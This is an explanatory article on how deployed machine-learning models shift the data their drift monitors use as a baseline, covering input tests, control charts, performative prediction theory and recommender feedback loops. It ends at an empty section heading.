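# How deploying a model changes the data its monitors were calibrated on

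## What a monitor's baseline is and how deployment can move it

A machine-learning model is a rule that a computer derives from past data. An organisation deploys the model when it uses it on live cases, as when a bank uses one to block card payments or a hospital uses one to pick out patients for follow-up appointments. Live data can come to differ from the past data, and a model that worked last year may then go wrong without producing an error message. Operators therefore run a monitor, a procedure that compares incoming data, or the model's performance, with a record of what normal looked like and raises an alarm when the difference is large. That record is the monitor's baseline, or reference distribution.

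Much of the method for monitoring against a baseline comes from factories, where charting bolt diameters has no effect on the bolts, but a deployed model often affects what its monitors measure. Fraudsters learn which payments a bank's model blocks, and a patient whom a model flags as high-risk gets a follow-up appointment that keeps them out of hospital. A baseline from before the launch then describes conditions that the launch has changed.

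### Building a monitor

A bank that wants to monitor its card payments, for example, first collects a baseline, such as a month of payments that its investigators have checked and found to be honest. It then chooses a score, a single number for how unusual a payment is, and calibrates the monitor by setting a threshold that only a chosen share of the baseline scores exceed. If the bank accepts false alarms on 1% of honest payments, the threshold is the 99th percentile of the baseline scores. The bank then scores every new payment and investigates those above the threshold. The 1% rate applies to new data only as long as new honest payments resemble those in the baseline.

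The false-alarm rate estimated from the baseline is approximate even if the pattern of payments never changes. If the bank sets its threshold at the tenth-highest score among 1,000 baseline payments, the true false-alarm rate will usually be between 0.5% and 1.7%, depending on which payments happened to be in the baseline.

In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources and divided monitoring into six stages, from defining the monitor to responding to its alarms. The first stage includes choosing a baseline and threshold, and they note that different choices can lead to different conclusions from the same measurement. They also found little evidence on how well monitors work. Of the 78 sources that present a monitoring approach or tool, 45 report no formal evaluation and only nine report one in live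 production, the only setting where a model's effect on its own data could show up.

### Input comparisons, control charts and error rates

Some monitors compare the current distribution of the model's inputs with the baseline distribution. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test does this with cumulative curves. For each value of an input, such as income, it calculates the share of cases at or below that value in the baseline and in the new data, then finds the largest gap between the two shares. The monitor raises an alarm if that gap is too large to be plausibly due to chance. With enough data, almost any gap meets that condition, even one too small to matter. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which half of a lender's 100,000 baseline customers are men, compared with 50.5% of a later sample of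 the same size. The test gives a p-value of 0.15%, which counts as a change in the population by any usual standard, although the difference is too small to matter to a lender.

Banks more often use the population stability index. The analyst sorts customers into $k$ groups, writes $q_j$ for group $j$'s share of the baseline and $P_j$ for its share of the new data, and computes

$$\mathrm{PSI}=\sum_{j=1}^{k}(P_j-q_j)\,\ln\frac{P_j}{q_j}.$$

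By a common rule of thumb, an index below 0.1 means no substantial change and an index of 0.25 or more means a substantial one. The shift from 50% to 50.5% gives an index of 0.0001. If two groups start out equal in size, the split has to reach about 66 to 34 before the index passes 0.1, and about 74 to 26 before it passes 0.25. Du Pisanie and colleagues report that critics object to the rule because it ignores the sample size and the number of groups. The index also becomes infinite if a group is empty on one side of the comparison.

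A control chart tracks a process over time by plotting a running statistic against a limit, and the operator treats a crossing as an alarm. *Phase I Distribution-Free Control Charts for Individual Observations Using Runs and Patterns* (2025) describes two phases. In Phase I, the operator checks that past data came from a stable process and uses them to estimate the chart's parameters. In Phase II, the chart runs on new data, and its reliability depends on Phase I having gone well. According to *A Review of Artificial Intelligence Impacting Statistical Process Monitoring and Future Directions* (2025), the usual guideline is to take 20 to 25 samples of four or five observations each (at most 125 measurements) from a steady period, but most users without extensive statistical training assume the period was steady without checking. *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the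 Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (2026) warns that limits estimated from a Phase I sample are uncertain, and that the chart may need very large samples to perform roughly as intended.

The simplest charts judge each observation separately. The CUSUM chart (for "cumulative sum") adds up small deviations, so that a modest but lasting shift eventually shows. If $y_i$ is the $i$-th observation, in standard deviations from the baseline mean, the upper sum is

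$$C_i=\max(0,\;C_{i-1}+y_i-k),$$

and the chart signals when $C_i$ exceeds a limit $h$. The allowance $k$, often one half, drains the sum while the process is stable. A second sum does the same for downward shifts. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* runs the chart on fifteen measurements from a process with a standard deviation of 5, whose mean rises from 50 to about 56.5 after the seventh. No single measurement strays three standard deviations from 50, so a simple chart with limits at that distance stays silent. With $h=5$, the CUSUM stands at 0.14 after the seventh measurement and reaches 5.9 at the twelfth, which is an alarm on the fifth measurement after the rise.

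The same chapter gives average run lengths, the average number of observations before an alarm. On a stable process, the CUSUM runs for 465 observations and the simple chart for 370. After a shift of half a standard deviation, the CUSUM takes 38 observations to raise an alarm and the simple chart takes 155. The CUSUM therefore suits an operator who is worried about small shifts. But if the half-deviation shift is harmless, such as a side effect of customers getting used to a new model, the CUSUM is the worse choice because it raises a needless alarm about every 38 observations.

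The most direct kind of monitor counts the model's mistakes, which requires labels, the outcomes that show whether each prediction was right. Labels arrive slowly. A lender that approves 100 customers with an average 12-month default risk of 5% expects five defaults, but it has to wait 12 months to count them. Even if the 5% estimate is right, ten or more defaults would occur by chance about 3% of the time. Naveed and colleagues note that in other settings labels never arrive, or corrective action removes them. Operators fall back on comparing inputs, although *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes the correlation between input drift and loss of performance as weak.

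### Kinds of drift

Drift is a change over time in the process that generates the data. If $X$ stands for a case's inputs and $Y$ for its label, drift is any change in their joint distribution $P(X,Y)$. Input drift changes $P(X)$, as when more students apply for loans. Label drift changes $P(Y)$, as when a larger share of applicants default. The relation between the two, $P(Y\mid X)$, can also change, as when applicants who look like last year's default more often. Žliobaitė (2010) points out in *Learning under Concept Drift* that random noise does not count as drift, because the source of the data is still the same.

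Žliobaitė also treats separately the case where the inputs change within only one class. For example, fraudsters may switch tactics while honest payments stay the same. The overall distribution of payments barely changes because fraud is rare, but a pattern that used to suggest an honest payment may now suggest fraud. A comparison of all inputs would probably miss this, though it would readily detect a harmless change in how honest customers shop.

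Concept drift, a change in the relation between inputs and labels, does the most direct damage to a model, but operators monitor it least. Naveed and colleagues found it among the monitored properties in only two of their 94 sources, while input drift was among the most commonly monitored properties.

Drift can also be classified by its cause. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) calls drift performative when a deployed model causes it and intrinsic when anything else does. In the field's notation, a distribution map $D$ assigns to each model the data distribution that results from deploying it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives hospital examples. An ageing population is intrinsic drift, since it would have happened without the model. If a model that sorts incoming patients by urgency changes who arrives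 and when, that is performative drift in the inputs, and the link between symptoms and illness doesn't change. If a high-risk prediction prompts an appointment that prevents a readmission, the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed, because patients with the same inputs used to be readmitted.

Performative and intrinsic drift can occur at the same time, and Gower-Winter and colleagues stress that ordinary drift detectors react to both without distinguishing them. An alarm after a launch may therefore mean that the model has changed its surroundings, or that the data has shifted for an unrelated reason, such as the time of year.

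### What happens to the alarms

To see how much a modest shift can matter, suppose the scores of the bank's legitimate payments follow a normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the monitor flags every payment that scores above 2.33, it flags 1% of these. The scores of fraudulent payments have the same spread around a mean of 3, so the monitor flags about 75% of them.

Now the bank deploys its model, and honest customers adjust. They might split large purchases or switch to a payment method that the model rarely blocks, and their average score rises by half a standard deviation. Their payments are still honest, but the threshold is now only 1.83 standard deviations above the honest average. About 3.4% of honest payments cross it, more than triple the previous rate of false alarms.

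Fraudsters also adjust, but in the other direction. They learn to look more ordinary, and their average score drops from 3 to 2. Most fraud now falls below the threshold, and the detection rate drops from about 75% to 37%. Missed fraud raises no alarm, so fraud triggers fewer alarms than before.

Together, the two movements make an alarm much less likely to indicate fraud. With 100 fraudulent payments for every 100,000 honest ones, about one in fourteen of the bank's alarms used to be a real fraud. Now about one in ninety is, and investigators who find so little fraud will sooner or later stop checking carefully. The bank can recalibrate by raising the threshold to 2.83, which brings false alarms back to 1%, but it then catches only 20% of the fraud.

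Updating a monitor's baseline automatically can keep it from going stale, but it can also cause a third failure, absorption, in which the harm becomes part of the baseline. With the original curves, suppose the bank resets its threshold every week to the 99th percentile of the previous week's scores, and a fraud ring begins to supply 5% of all payments, with an average score of 3. In the ring's first week, the alarm rate jumps from 1% to 4.7%. By the next week, the baseline includes the ring's payments, the threshold has risen to about 3.85, and the alarm rate is back at 1%, because the rule always sets the threshold above 99% of recent scores. About 80% of the fraud now gets through, but someone watching only the alarm rate would conclude that the problem had passed.

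Measurements from industrial control systems, the computers that run plants and utilities, show the same dilemma. *Where Does Detection Fail?* (2026) reports on four attack detectors whose baselines no longer fit normal operation. With a fixed threshold, about 80% of normal moments were flagged as suspect. Versions that relearned the baseline every hour from the previous 12 hours detected between 1.0% and 71.2% of the moments under attack, and a low false alarm rate did not guarantee a detection rate near the top of that range. *Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data* (2026) makes the same point about login records, where an attacker who is active during the window used to learn the baseline becomes part of it unless the operator excludes flagged events.

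### Four routes from deployment to drift

Deployment changes the data through users, adversaries, recorded outcomes and markets. Users are the most benign of these and mainly cause false alarms, because people adapt to a service and their new habits are as normal as the old ones. The line between users and adversaries is blurred, however. Fybish and Susnjak imagine a patient who knows that high-risk people get extra care and exaggerates some symptoms at the discharge interview. That patient is hardly an attacker, but the model's use has made its inputs less truthful.

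Adversaries such as fraudsters, spammers and malware writers try to defeat a detector by changing whatever it has learned to recognise. Gower-Winter and colleagues describe the result as a self-negating loop that forces the operator to retrain constantly.

When a monitor uses recorded outcomes, deployment changes the labels themselves because people act on the predictions. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, consider a model that predicts which patients will be back in hospital within 30 days. Clinicians who trust it book follow-up appointments for the patients it marks as high-risk. Fewer of those patients return, so the model appears to be failing on a monitor that tracks their readmission rate, when the appointments may be preventing readmissions. The bias can also make a model look better than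 it is. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, point to lenders who charge risky borrowers higher interest, which makes the predicted defaults more likely.

In a market, a deployed model can change the data that other firms use. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) cites the long-held view in finance that theoretical models of the market change the market. A forecast of share prices moves those prices once enough traders act on it. Each price is the label for one forecast and an input to the next, so labels and inputs drift together. A firm's baseline can also go out of date because of a model the firm has never seen. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a lender whose scorecard treats more than two credit enquiries in two months as a sign of high risk. When a new competitor scores the whole population for a marketing campaign, every customer's file gains an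 enquiry, and the first lender's scorecard rates people as riskier although their finances have not changed.

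## The mathematics of data that depend on the deployed model

Users, fraudsters, clinicians and traders respond to models in different ways, but the same mathematics covers them all because in each case the data are a function of the model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, trace economists' worry about this effect to Oskar Morgenstern, long before machine learning. Morgenstern held that a forecast published with enough authority changes the economic activity it is about and so invalidates itself. The Lucas critique later raised a similar worry about government policy. Other scholars replied to Morgenstern that a forecaster can in principle allow for the effect. Suppose the outcome is a percentage that varies continuously with the forecast. A forecast of 0% cannot be too high and a forecast of 100% cannot be too low, so some forecast from 0% to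 100% must be exactly right.

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) brought the problem into machine learning. They asked whether an organisation that simply keeps retraining its model will reach such a self-consistent prediction.

### Retraining as a moving target

Training a model means choosing its parameters, written $\theta$, to make a loss $\ell(z;\theta)$ small on average, where the loss measures how badly the model does on a case $z$. Ordinary theory takes that average over one fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues take it over $D(\theta)$, the distribution that the distribution map assigns to the model, and call the result the performative risk:

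$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

Here $\theta$ appears twice, since changing the model changes both the predictions and the data. Retraining deals with only one of these. It takes the data that the current model $\theta_t$ has produced and finds the best fit to them:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_t)}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

A model is performatively stable if this step returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk.

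Suppose the model is a single number $\theta$, a forecast of next month's demand on a standardised scale. Shops stock and advertise according to the forecast, so raising it by 1 raises average demand by 0.5. Demand is normally distributed with mean $0.3+0.5\theta$ and variance 1. With squared loss, the best forecast is the mean of the data, so each retraining replaces $\theta$ with $0.3+0.5\theta$. Starting from 0, the forecast goes to 0.3, 0.45, 0.525 and so on, approaching 0.6, where retraining changes nothing because $0.3+0.5\times0.6=0.6$.

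The operator calibrates a monitor while the forecast is still 0 and the mean outcome is 0.3, and sets its threshold at 2.63 so that 1% of normal outcomes exceed it.

| Forecast deployed | Mean outcome | Share above 2.63 | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 1.0% | 1.090 |
| 0.300 | 0.450 | 1.5% | 1.023 |
| 0.450 | 0.525 | 1.8% | 1.006 |
| 0.525 | 0.563 | 2.0% | 1.001 |
| 0.600 | 0.600 | 2.1% | 1.000 |

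The drift stops at the stable point, but the data do not go back to where they started. A monitor that keeps the original baseline will raise about twice the intended number of false alarms for as long as the model stays in use. A monitor that compares each month with the month before will stop detecting drift. A monitor of the model's error will show steady improvement throughout. All three measure correctly, but an operator who sees only one can easily misread the situation.

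The first shift in the mean, from 0.3 to 0.45, is only half of the total shift. The total is the first shift divided by one minus the slope, which is 0.5 here. If the slope were 0.9, the total would be ten times the first shift, and the mean would settle at 3.0. Retraining would still converge, but it would take 29 rounds to close 95% of the gap, and about 65% of normal outcomes would then exceed the old threshold. An operator therefore cannot judge from a model's stability whether the old baseline is still usable.

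### When retraining settles

To say how strongly data respond in general, Perdomo and colleagues measure the distance between two distributions by the earth mover's distance $W_1$, the least average distance over which one has to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. The distribution map has sensitivity $\varepsilon$ if, for every pair of models,

$$W_1\big(D(\theta),D(\theta')\big)\le\varepsilon\,\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert.$$

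In the demand example, raising the forecast by 1 slides the whole bell curve by 0.5, so $\varepsilon=0.5$.

Two properties of the loss matter as well. Its strong convexity $\gamma$ is the least amount by which it curves upwards as the parameters change. Its smoothness $\beta$ is a ceiling on how fast its slope can change when either the parameters or the data change. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model whenever

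$$\varepsilon<\frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

If the deployed model changes by one unit, the data move by at most $\varepsilon$, and the slope of the average loss changes by at most $\beta\varepsilon$. Because the loss curves at a rate of at least $\gamma$, its lowest point, where the slope is zero, moves by at most $\beta\varepsilon/\gamma$. If that ratio is below 1, each retraining moves the model less than the one before, and the distance to the stable point is multiplied by at most that ratio every round. For squared loss on a single number, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ both equal 2, so the condition is $\varepsilon<1$. With $\varepsilon=0.5$, the distance halves every round, as in the table.

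If the loss is not strongly convex, repeated retraining can fail to converge, however weakly the data respond to the model. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a loss proportional to $y\theta$, with $\theta$ between −1 and 1 and outcomes $y$ equal to $\varepsilon\theta$ for a small positive $\varepsilon$. This loss is linear in $\theta$, so its minimum is always at one end of the range. Deploying $\theta = 1$ makes outcomes slightly positive, so retraining moves $\theta$ to −1. Outcomes then become slightly negative, so the next retraining moves $\theta$ back to 1, and the cycle repeats indefinitely.

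An operator can increase $\gamma$ through regularisation, a standard technique that penalises large parameters. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) warn in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that regularising enough to satisfy the condition may remove the equilibria worth finding.

### When it does not

If the demand example uses 1.2 instead of 0.5, retraining from 0 gives 0.3, 0.66, 1.09, 1.61, 2.23 and 2.98, with each step larger than the last. By the sixth figure the mean outcome is above the alarm threshold, so more than half of normal outcomes trigger an alarm. A stable forecast exists at −1.5, but retraining moves away from it. If the response is negative, as when drivers avoid a road because an app predicts that it will be busy, the forecast can swing back and forth instead. With mean $0.3-1.2\theta$ it goes 0.3, −0.06, 0.37, −0.15, 0.48, in ever wider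 swings. Real quantities have limits, so in practice a runaway forecast would hit a ceiling or start to cycle.

The condition is a worst-case guarantee, so a particular system can violate it and still settle. But Anagnostides and colleagues prove that once $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ exceeds 1, finding even an approximately stable model is, in general, as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, which nobody knows how to do efficiently. This is true even for a quadratic loss and data that respond linearly to the model. The difficulty comes from having many parameters, since the one-parameter case above can be solved in a line of algebra.

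A stable model may not exist when the data change abruptly at a cutoff. Perdomo and colleagues describe outcomes that all equal 1 when $\theta$ is below one half and 0 when it is above. The best fit to all ones is $\theta = 1$, which makes every outcome 0, and the best fit to all zeros is $\theta = 0$, which makes every outcome 1. Retraining therefore alternates between the two, and no stable model exists. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, argue that such jumps are common because organisations often act on a prediction only when it crosses a cutoff, as when a school gives extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is low.

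*Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) analyzes a lender that approves everyone above a credit score. A small change in the cutoff affects the decision only for applicants whose scores lie between the old and new cutoffs. The sensitivity, measured by differences in probability, is at most the effect of a loan on a borrower's chance of default times the density of applicants near the cutoff. If a loan changes that chance by 0.2 and applicants are at most twice as dense there as they would be if spread evenly, the sensitivity is at most 0.4. The main danger is a model that gives many people the same score, such as a scorecard with five grades, because moving the cutoff by one grade can reclassify a fifth of the population at once.

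Farina and Perdomo avoid both the hardness result and the jumps by having the operator pick at random among several models instead of deploying a single one. The models come from an algorithm whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight. When the loss is strongly convex, retraining on all past data, instead of only the latest batch, is one such algorithm. No single model would have done better on the data that result from the random choice, and the proof requires no assumption about how people respond.

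That is reassuring for someone choosing a model, but less so for someone running a monitor. In the cutoff example, suppose outcomes equal 1 at exactly one half and we retrain on all past data. Starting from 0, the model goes to 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5 and converges to one half, while the outcomes keep alternating between 1 and 0. The mixture of models is stable in Farina and Perdomo's sense, but the monitor has no settled distribution to use as a baseline.

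### Stable and optimal models

In the demand example the stable forecast is also the optimal one, because the forecast moves demand without making it any more or less predictable. Perdomo and colleagues show with a biased coin how the two can come apart. A feature $X$ is either 1 or −1, and the coin lands heads with probability $\tfrac12+\mu X+\varepsilon\theta X$. The model predicts $\tfrac12+\theta X$, so a bolder prediction makes the coin more biased. Under squared loss the stable and optimal parameters are

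$$\theta_{\mathrm{PS}}=\frac{\mu}{1-\varepsilon},\qquad \theta_{\mathrm{PO}}=\frac{\mu}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

With $\mu$ and $\varepsilon$ both 0.2, the stable model predicts heads with probability 75% when $X=1$, and 75% of those tosses land heads. The optimal model predicts 83%, but only 77% land heads. Its loss is still lower, 0.183 against 0.188, because its exaggerated predictions make the coin easier to predict. A monitor that compares predicted with observed frequencies would raise an alarm for the optimal model but not for the stable one.

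Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models lie within $2L_z\varepsilon/\gamma$ of each other, where $L_z$ limits how fast the loss changes with the data, so the gap is small when the data depend only weakly on the model. But Farina and Perdomo cite constructed cases where a stable model has the highest performative risk of all. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* points out that stability has a practical advantage, because an operator can check it using data from the deployed model alone. To confirm that a model is optimal, the operator would need to know what data every alternative would have produced.

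### Data that respond slowly

So far the data have jumped to $D(\theta)$ as soon as the model went live. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* observes that the basic theory leaves the delay unspecified, and that it might be hours for traffic and years for loan applicants. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, let the new distribution depend on the previous one as well as on the model. In one version a fixed share $\delta$ of the data catches up in each period:

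$$d_t=(1-\delta)\,d_{t-1}+\delta\,D(\theta_t).$$

Suppose the operator does not change the model, and each period a fraction $\delta$ of the data that still reflects the old conditions catches up. After $t$ periods, the share that still reflects the old conditions is $(1-\delta)^t$. If $\delta$ is 0.25 per week, 32% is left after four weeks, and it takes 11 weeks to get below 5%. If $\delta$ is 0.05 per week, it takes 59 weeks. The value of $\delta$ therefore determines how long to wait before collecting a new baseline.

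Suppose the operator of the demand forecast moves directly from 0 to 0.6 and stays there, with a quarter of the data catching up each week. A baseline from the fourth week would give a threshold of about 2.85. Once all the data had caught up, the false-alarm rate would be 1.2%, well below the 2.1% from the old baseline. Collecting a baseline early is therefore not always a serious mistake, though it becomes one when the total shift is large.

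The operator will not know $\delta$, but can estimate it by holding the model fixed and tracking the weekly mean. In this example the mean rises by 0.075, then 0.056, then 0.042, so each rise is three quarters of the one before. If the pattern continues, the remaining rises will total $0.042\times0.75/0.25$, or about 0.13. The method needs a lot of data, because even with 10,000 cases a week, each weekly change has a standard error of 0.014, a third of the size of the third rise.

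It also fails if people respond in separate waves. Brown and colleagues consider a population of $k$ groups, where the first reacts to the current model, the second to the previous model, and so on. The data can then look settled until the next group reacts. In their simulation of three such groups of borrowers, each starting as a copy of the same 18,357 credit records, retraining every round reached the stable point sooner than retraining every third round at every setting they tried. Collecting a baseline still requires waiting three rounds with the same model, because only then do all three groups reflect it. Accuracy also levelled off well before the models stopped changing, except where borrowers responded most strongly, so steady accuracy is poor evidence that the data have settled.

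Slow responses can also hide how strong the feedback is. In another of their examples, the next outcome is $1+\varepsilon d+\varepsilon\theta$, where $d$ is the current outcome. With $\varepsilon=0.6$, a one-unit change in the model moves the outcome by 0.6 in the first round, which looks safe because it is below 1. But each round's outcome feeds the next, so the eventual change is 1.5 units and retraining diverges. Brown and colleagues prove that systems with this kind of memory converge if $\varepsilon(1+\beta/\gamma)<1$, which for squared loss halves the permitted sensitivity. An operator who estimates the feedback from the first week after a launch may wrongly conclude that retraining is safe.

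### When a prediction changes its own case

The distribution map allows a model to affect anything, including people it never scored. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2022) studies a narrower case, in which a prediction about a person can change only that person's outcome, not their features. A school that gives extra help to a student with a low predicted chance of graduating does not change the student's past grades, but may change whether the student graduates. The biased coin above also fits this case, but a navigation app does not, because each driver's journey time depends on what the app told other drivers.

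A monitor that compares only inputs cannot detect outcome performativity, which shifts the relation between inputs and outcomes whenever the operator changes the model. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, work out by how much when the effect is linear, so that the expected outcome is some function of the features plus $\alpha$ times the prediction. Suppose an analyst fits a model to outcomes recorded while model $f$ was in use, and tests it while model $g$ is in use. Under squared loss the error rises by

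$$\alpha^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)-g(x))^2\big].$$

If $\alpha$ is 0.5 and the two models' predictions typically differ by 0.2, the squared error rises by 0.01, although only the model has changed. A monitor with a baseline from the old model's deployment could raise an alarm because of this increase alone.

The remedy starts with recording which prediction each person received. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues show that features and outcomes alone are not enough. Even with this record, the data may not be enough when the prediction is a fixed function of the features, because they then contain no two people with the same features and different predictions. Some randomness in the predictions solves this, and predictions that take only a few distinct values also solve it under further conditions.

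When a model's predictions influence the data, their accuracy is a poor guide to whether they do good. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that accurate prediction is always possible, whatever form that influence takes, but that the accurate predictions are often undesirable. Fybish and Susnjak describe a hospital model that predicts a patient's death, leading doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies. An error-rate monitor would count that prediction as correct.

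### How far the assumptions hold

The theory's weakest point is the distribution map. Perdomo and colleagues assume that deploying the same model at two different times produces the same data, which rules out intrinsic drift. Farina and Perdomo describe newer work that combines the model's effect with an outside distribution that shifts on its own, and their own result allows for any history. But that result's guarantee is about average loss over the whole period, which is little help in choosing a baseline for next month.

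The map from a deployed model to the data it produces is also usually unknown. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* reports no dataset that records a real one, because collecting it would mean deploying many models on real people and waiting for the response to each. Most experiments take real records and add an invented rule for how people react. Perdomo and colleagues, for example, used real credit data and had applicants shift their features in proportion to the model's weights. Retraining settled within a few rounds when the response was weak and diverged when it was strong. This supports the mathematics but is little evidence of how real borrowers behave. The same survey questions whether people could respond to a model's parameters, since they normally see only its decisions. Some newer theory therefore measures how sensitive the data are to changes in the model's outputs instead.

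Fybish and Susnjak add that retraining can end at different stable points depending on where it starts, and that it may favour the majority group. The first point matters for monitoring because two teams with the same customers and method could end up with different, equally stable baselines. Brown and colleagues see no clear way to verify that a fixed response rule exists, let alone how sensitive it is, and recommend reading their guarantees as conditional. The theory is most useful to an operator as a list of what to measure: how far the data moved after the last change of model, how quickly they moved, and whether the next change moved them less.

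### Monitors that act

A monitor that only writes to a log does not affect the data. If a monitor's alarms block payments or send patients to a specialist, people respond to the alarms as they respond to the model, and the alarm threshold belongs in $\theta$ with the other parameters. Changing the threshold is then also a deployment, and it can shift the distribution of the data that the operator used to choose the new value.

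The convergence argument also applies to an operator who repeatedly resets the threshold to the 99th percentile of recent scores. The threshold will settle on a value if moving it by one unit always moves that percentile by at most some fixed fraction of a unit. If the percentile moves by more than one unit, each correction leads to a larger one. Mahrous and Di Pietro find a similar limit for conformal prediction, which uses past errors to build prediction sets with a guaranteed coverage rate. They find that, at a stable point, no method can guarantee that rate with informative sets for every system whose sensitivity is 1 or more. A baseline for a monitor whose alarms lead to action should therefore record the threshold and the response to alarms at the time, since the same customers would have produced different data under another threshold.

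## How users change: recommendations, writing and shopping agents

A recommender system, the software that chooses which videos, articles or products each person sees, influences almost every record it later learns from. The system ranks items and shows the top few. The user clicks on some of them, and has to go looking for anything the system left out. The operator then retrains the recommender on the clicks, and often also uses them as a monitor's baseline for normal taste.

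Suppose a user likes music and sports videos equally and clicks on 10% of whichever kind appears. The feed happens to start with 60 music videos and 40 sports videos, so the user clicks on six and four. If the system divides the next feed in proportion to the clicks, the chance split of 60 to 40 persists. If it favours the more-clicked kind more strongly, say in proportion to the square of the clicks, music's share rises to 69%, 84% and 96% over the next three rounds. Someone watching the click totals would conclude that the user had come to prefer music. But the user still clicks on 10% of the videos shown of each kind, because only the user's exposure has changed.

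### Simulated users whose tastes never change

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulates this loop for a whole community of 100 users, with ten new items added each round. It assumes that users' tastes stay fixed. In each round, every user picks one item they have not tried, based on how much they expect to like it and its place in the list. The item in place $n$ has weight $n^{-0.8}$, so the tenth item must appeal to a user about six times as much as the top item to be picked over it.

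Chaney and colleagues compared six algorithms, four of them realistic. One ranks items by popularity, one matches item attributes to the user, one follows the choices of the user's friends, and one, matrix factorisation, infers hidden dimensions of taste from everyone's past choices. The other two are benchmarks, a random order and an ideal order based on what each user would truly like. The paper gives the length of a run as 1,000 rounds, but its training schedules add up to 100. *T-RECS* (2021), which describes a simulation tool, also uses 100 rounds in its replication.

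To measure how alike people's behaviour becomes, the researchers paired each user with the one whose profile in the recommender was most similar. They divided the number of items both had chosen by the number at least one had chosen. Two users who have each watched 50 videos, 10 of them the same, score 10/90, or 0.11. With 20 in common, they score 20/80, or 0.25. People with similar tastes should overlap somewhat anyway, so the researchers compared each score with the one the same pair would have had under ideal recommendations.

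Training the algorithms only once, halfway through, raised the overlap in users' choices slightly above the ideal level before it fell back. With retraining after every round, the overlap kept rising under every algorithm except the random one, but users did not like their choices any better. Even users paired at random became more alike than they would have under ideal recommendations, most of all when the system ranked by popularity. The users who benefited least from the platform tended to be those whose choices had moved closest to their neighbour's.

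A baseline that an operator collects after many rounds of retraining may therefore be too narrow. Suppose the spread of some usage score shrinks by 20% around the same average, and the operator recalibrates the monitor to flag the top 1% of users. If users went back to their original habits, the monitor would flag about 3% of them, even though those habits reflect their tastes better than the baseline does.

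The loop also distorts comparisons between old and new models. Chaney and colleagues warn that recorded clicks favour models similar to the one in use when the clicks were recorded. *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems* (2021) describes a study by Jadidinejad and colleagues that supports this with data from a platform that had shown items at random. Live trials do not fully avoid the problem. They usually give a small group the new model while everyone else stays on the old one, and *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025) points out that the majority's behaviour still determines what is popular and what goes into the training data.

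### If exposure changes taste

Chaney and colleagues assumed fixed tastes, but repeated exposure might also change what people want. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) distinguish a filter bubble, which is a narrow selection of items, from an echo chamber, which is a rise or fall in the user's own interest caused by repeatedly seeing the same kind of item.

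They write $\mu_t$ for a user's interest in an item after $t$ showings. In one simple version of their theory,

$$\mu_{t+1}=(1+k)\,\mu_t+b.$$

With $k=0.01$ and $b=0$, every showing strengthens a user's existing like or dislike by 1%. On the logistic curve that Jiang and colleagues use for clicks in their simulations, a user who starts at 0.1 clicks 52.5% of the time and one who starts at −0.1 clicks 47.5% of the time, a difference that few operators would notice. After 300 showings, the two users' interests are about 2 and −2, and they click 88% and 12% of the time.

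Jiang and colleagues call a user's interest in an item degenerate if it strays arbitrarily far from where it began. They prove that interest is certain to end up at one extreme or the other under three mild conditions: the system keeps showing the item forever, each showing moves interest by a limited amount, and the average movement is clearly upwards when interest is high enough and clearly downwards when it is low enough.

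The recommender affects how fast this happens. In their simulations, each click moved interest in an item by a fixed amount of up to 0.01, and each showing without a click moved it by the same amount in the opposite direction. Interests became extreme fastest with an algorithm that knew which items most reinforced the user's interest, followed by one that knew the user's current interests exactly. Two standard learning algorithms were slower, and showing items at random was slowest. Greater accuracy therefore doesn't protect against extremes. A little random exploration doesn't either, and it can speed up the process by uncovering the items that most reinforce the user's interest. A better safeguard is a steady supply of new items, so that the system never has to show the same item indefinitely.

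All of this depends on whether real interests respond to exposure as assumed. We cannot determine that from the theory, or from a log of clicks, since the clicks would narrow over time in both Chaney's model and Jiang's. Clicks per showing are more informative, but they can rise just because the system has become better at choosing items. Researchers have used audits and experiments on real platforms to distinguish changed exposure from changed taste.

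### Changes in what people see and watch

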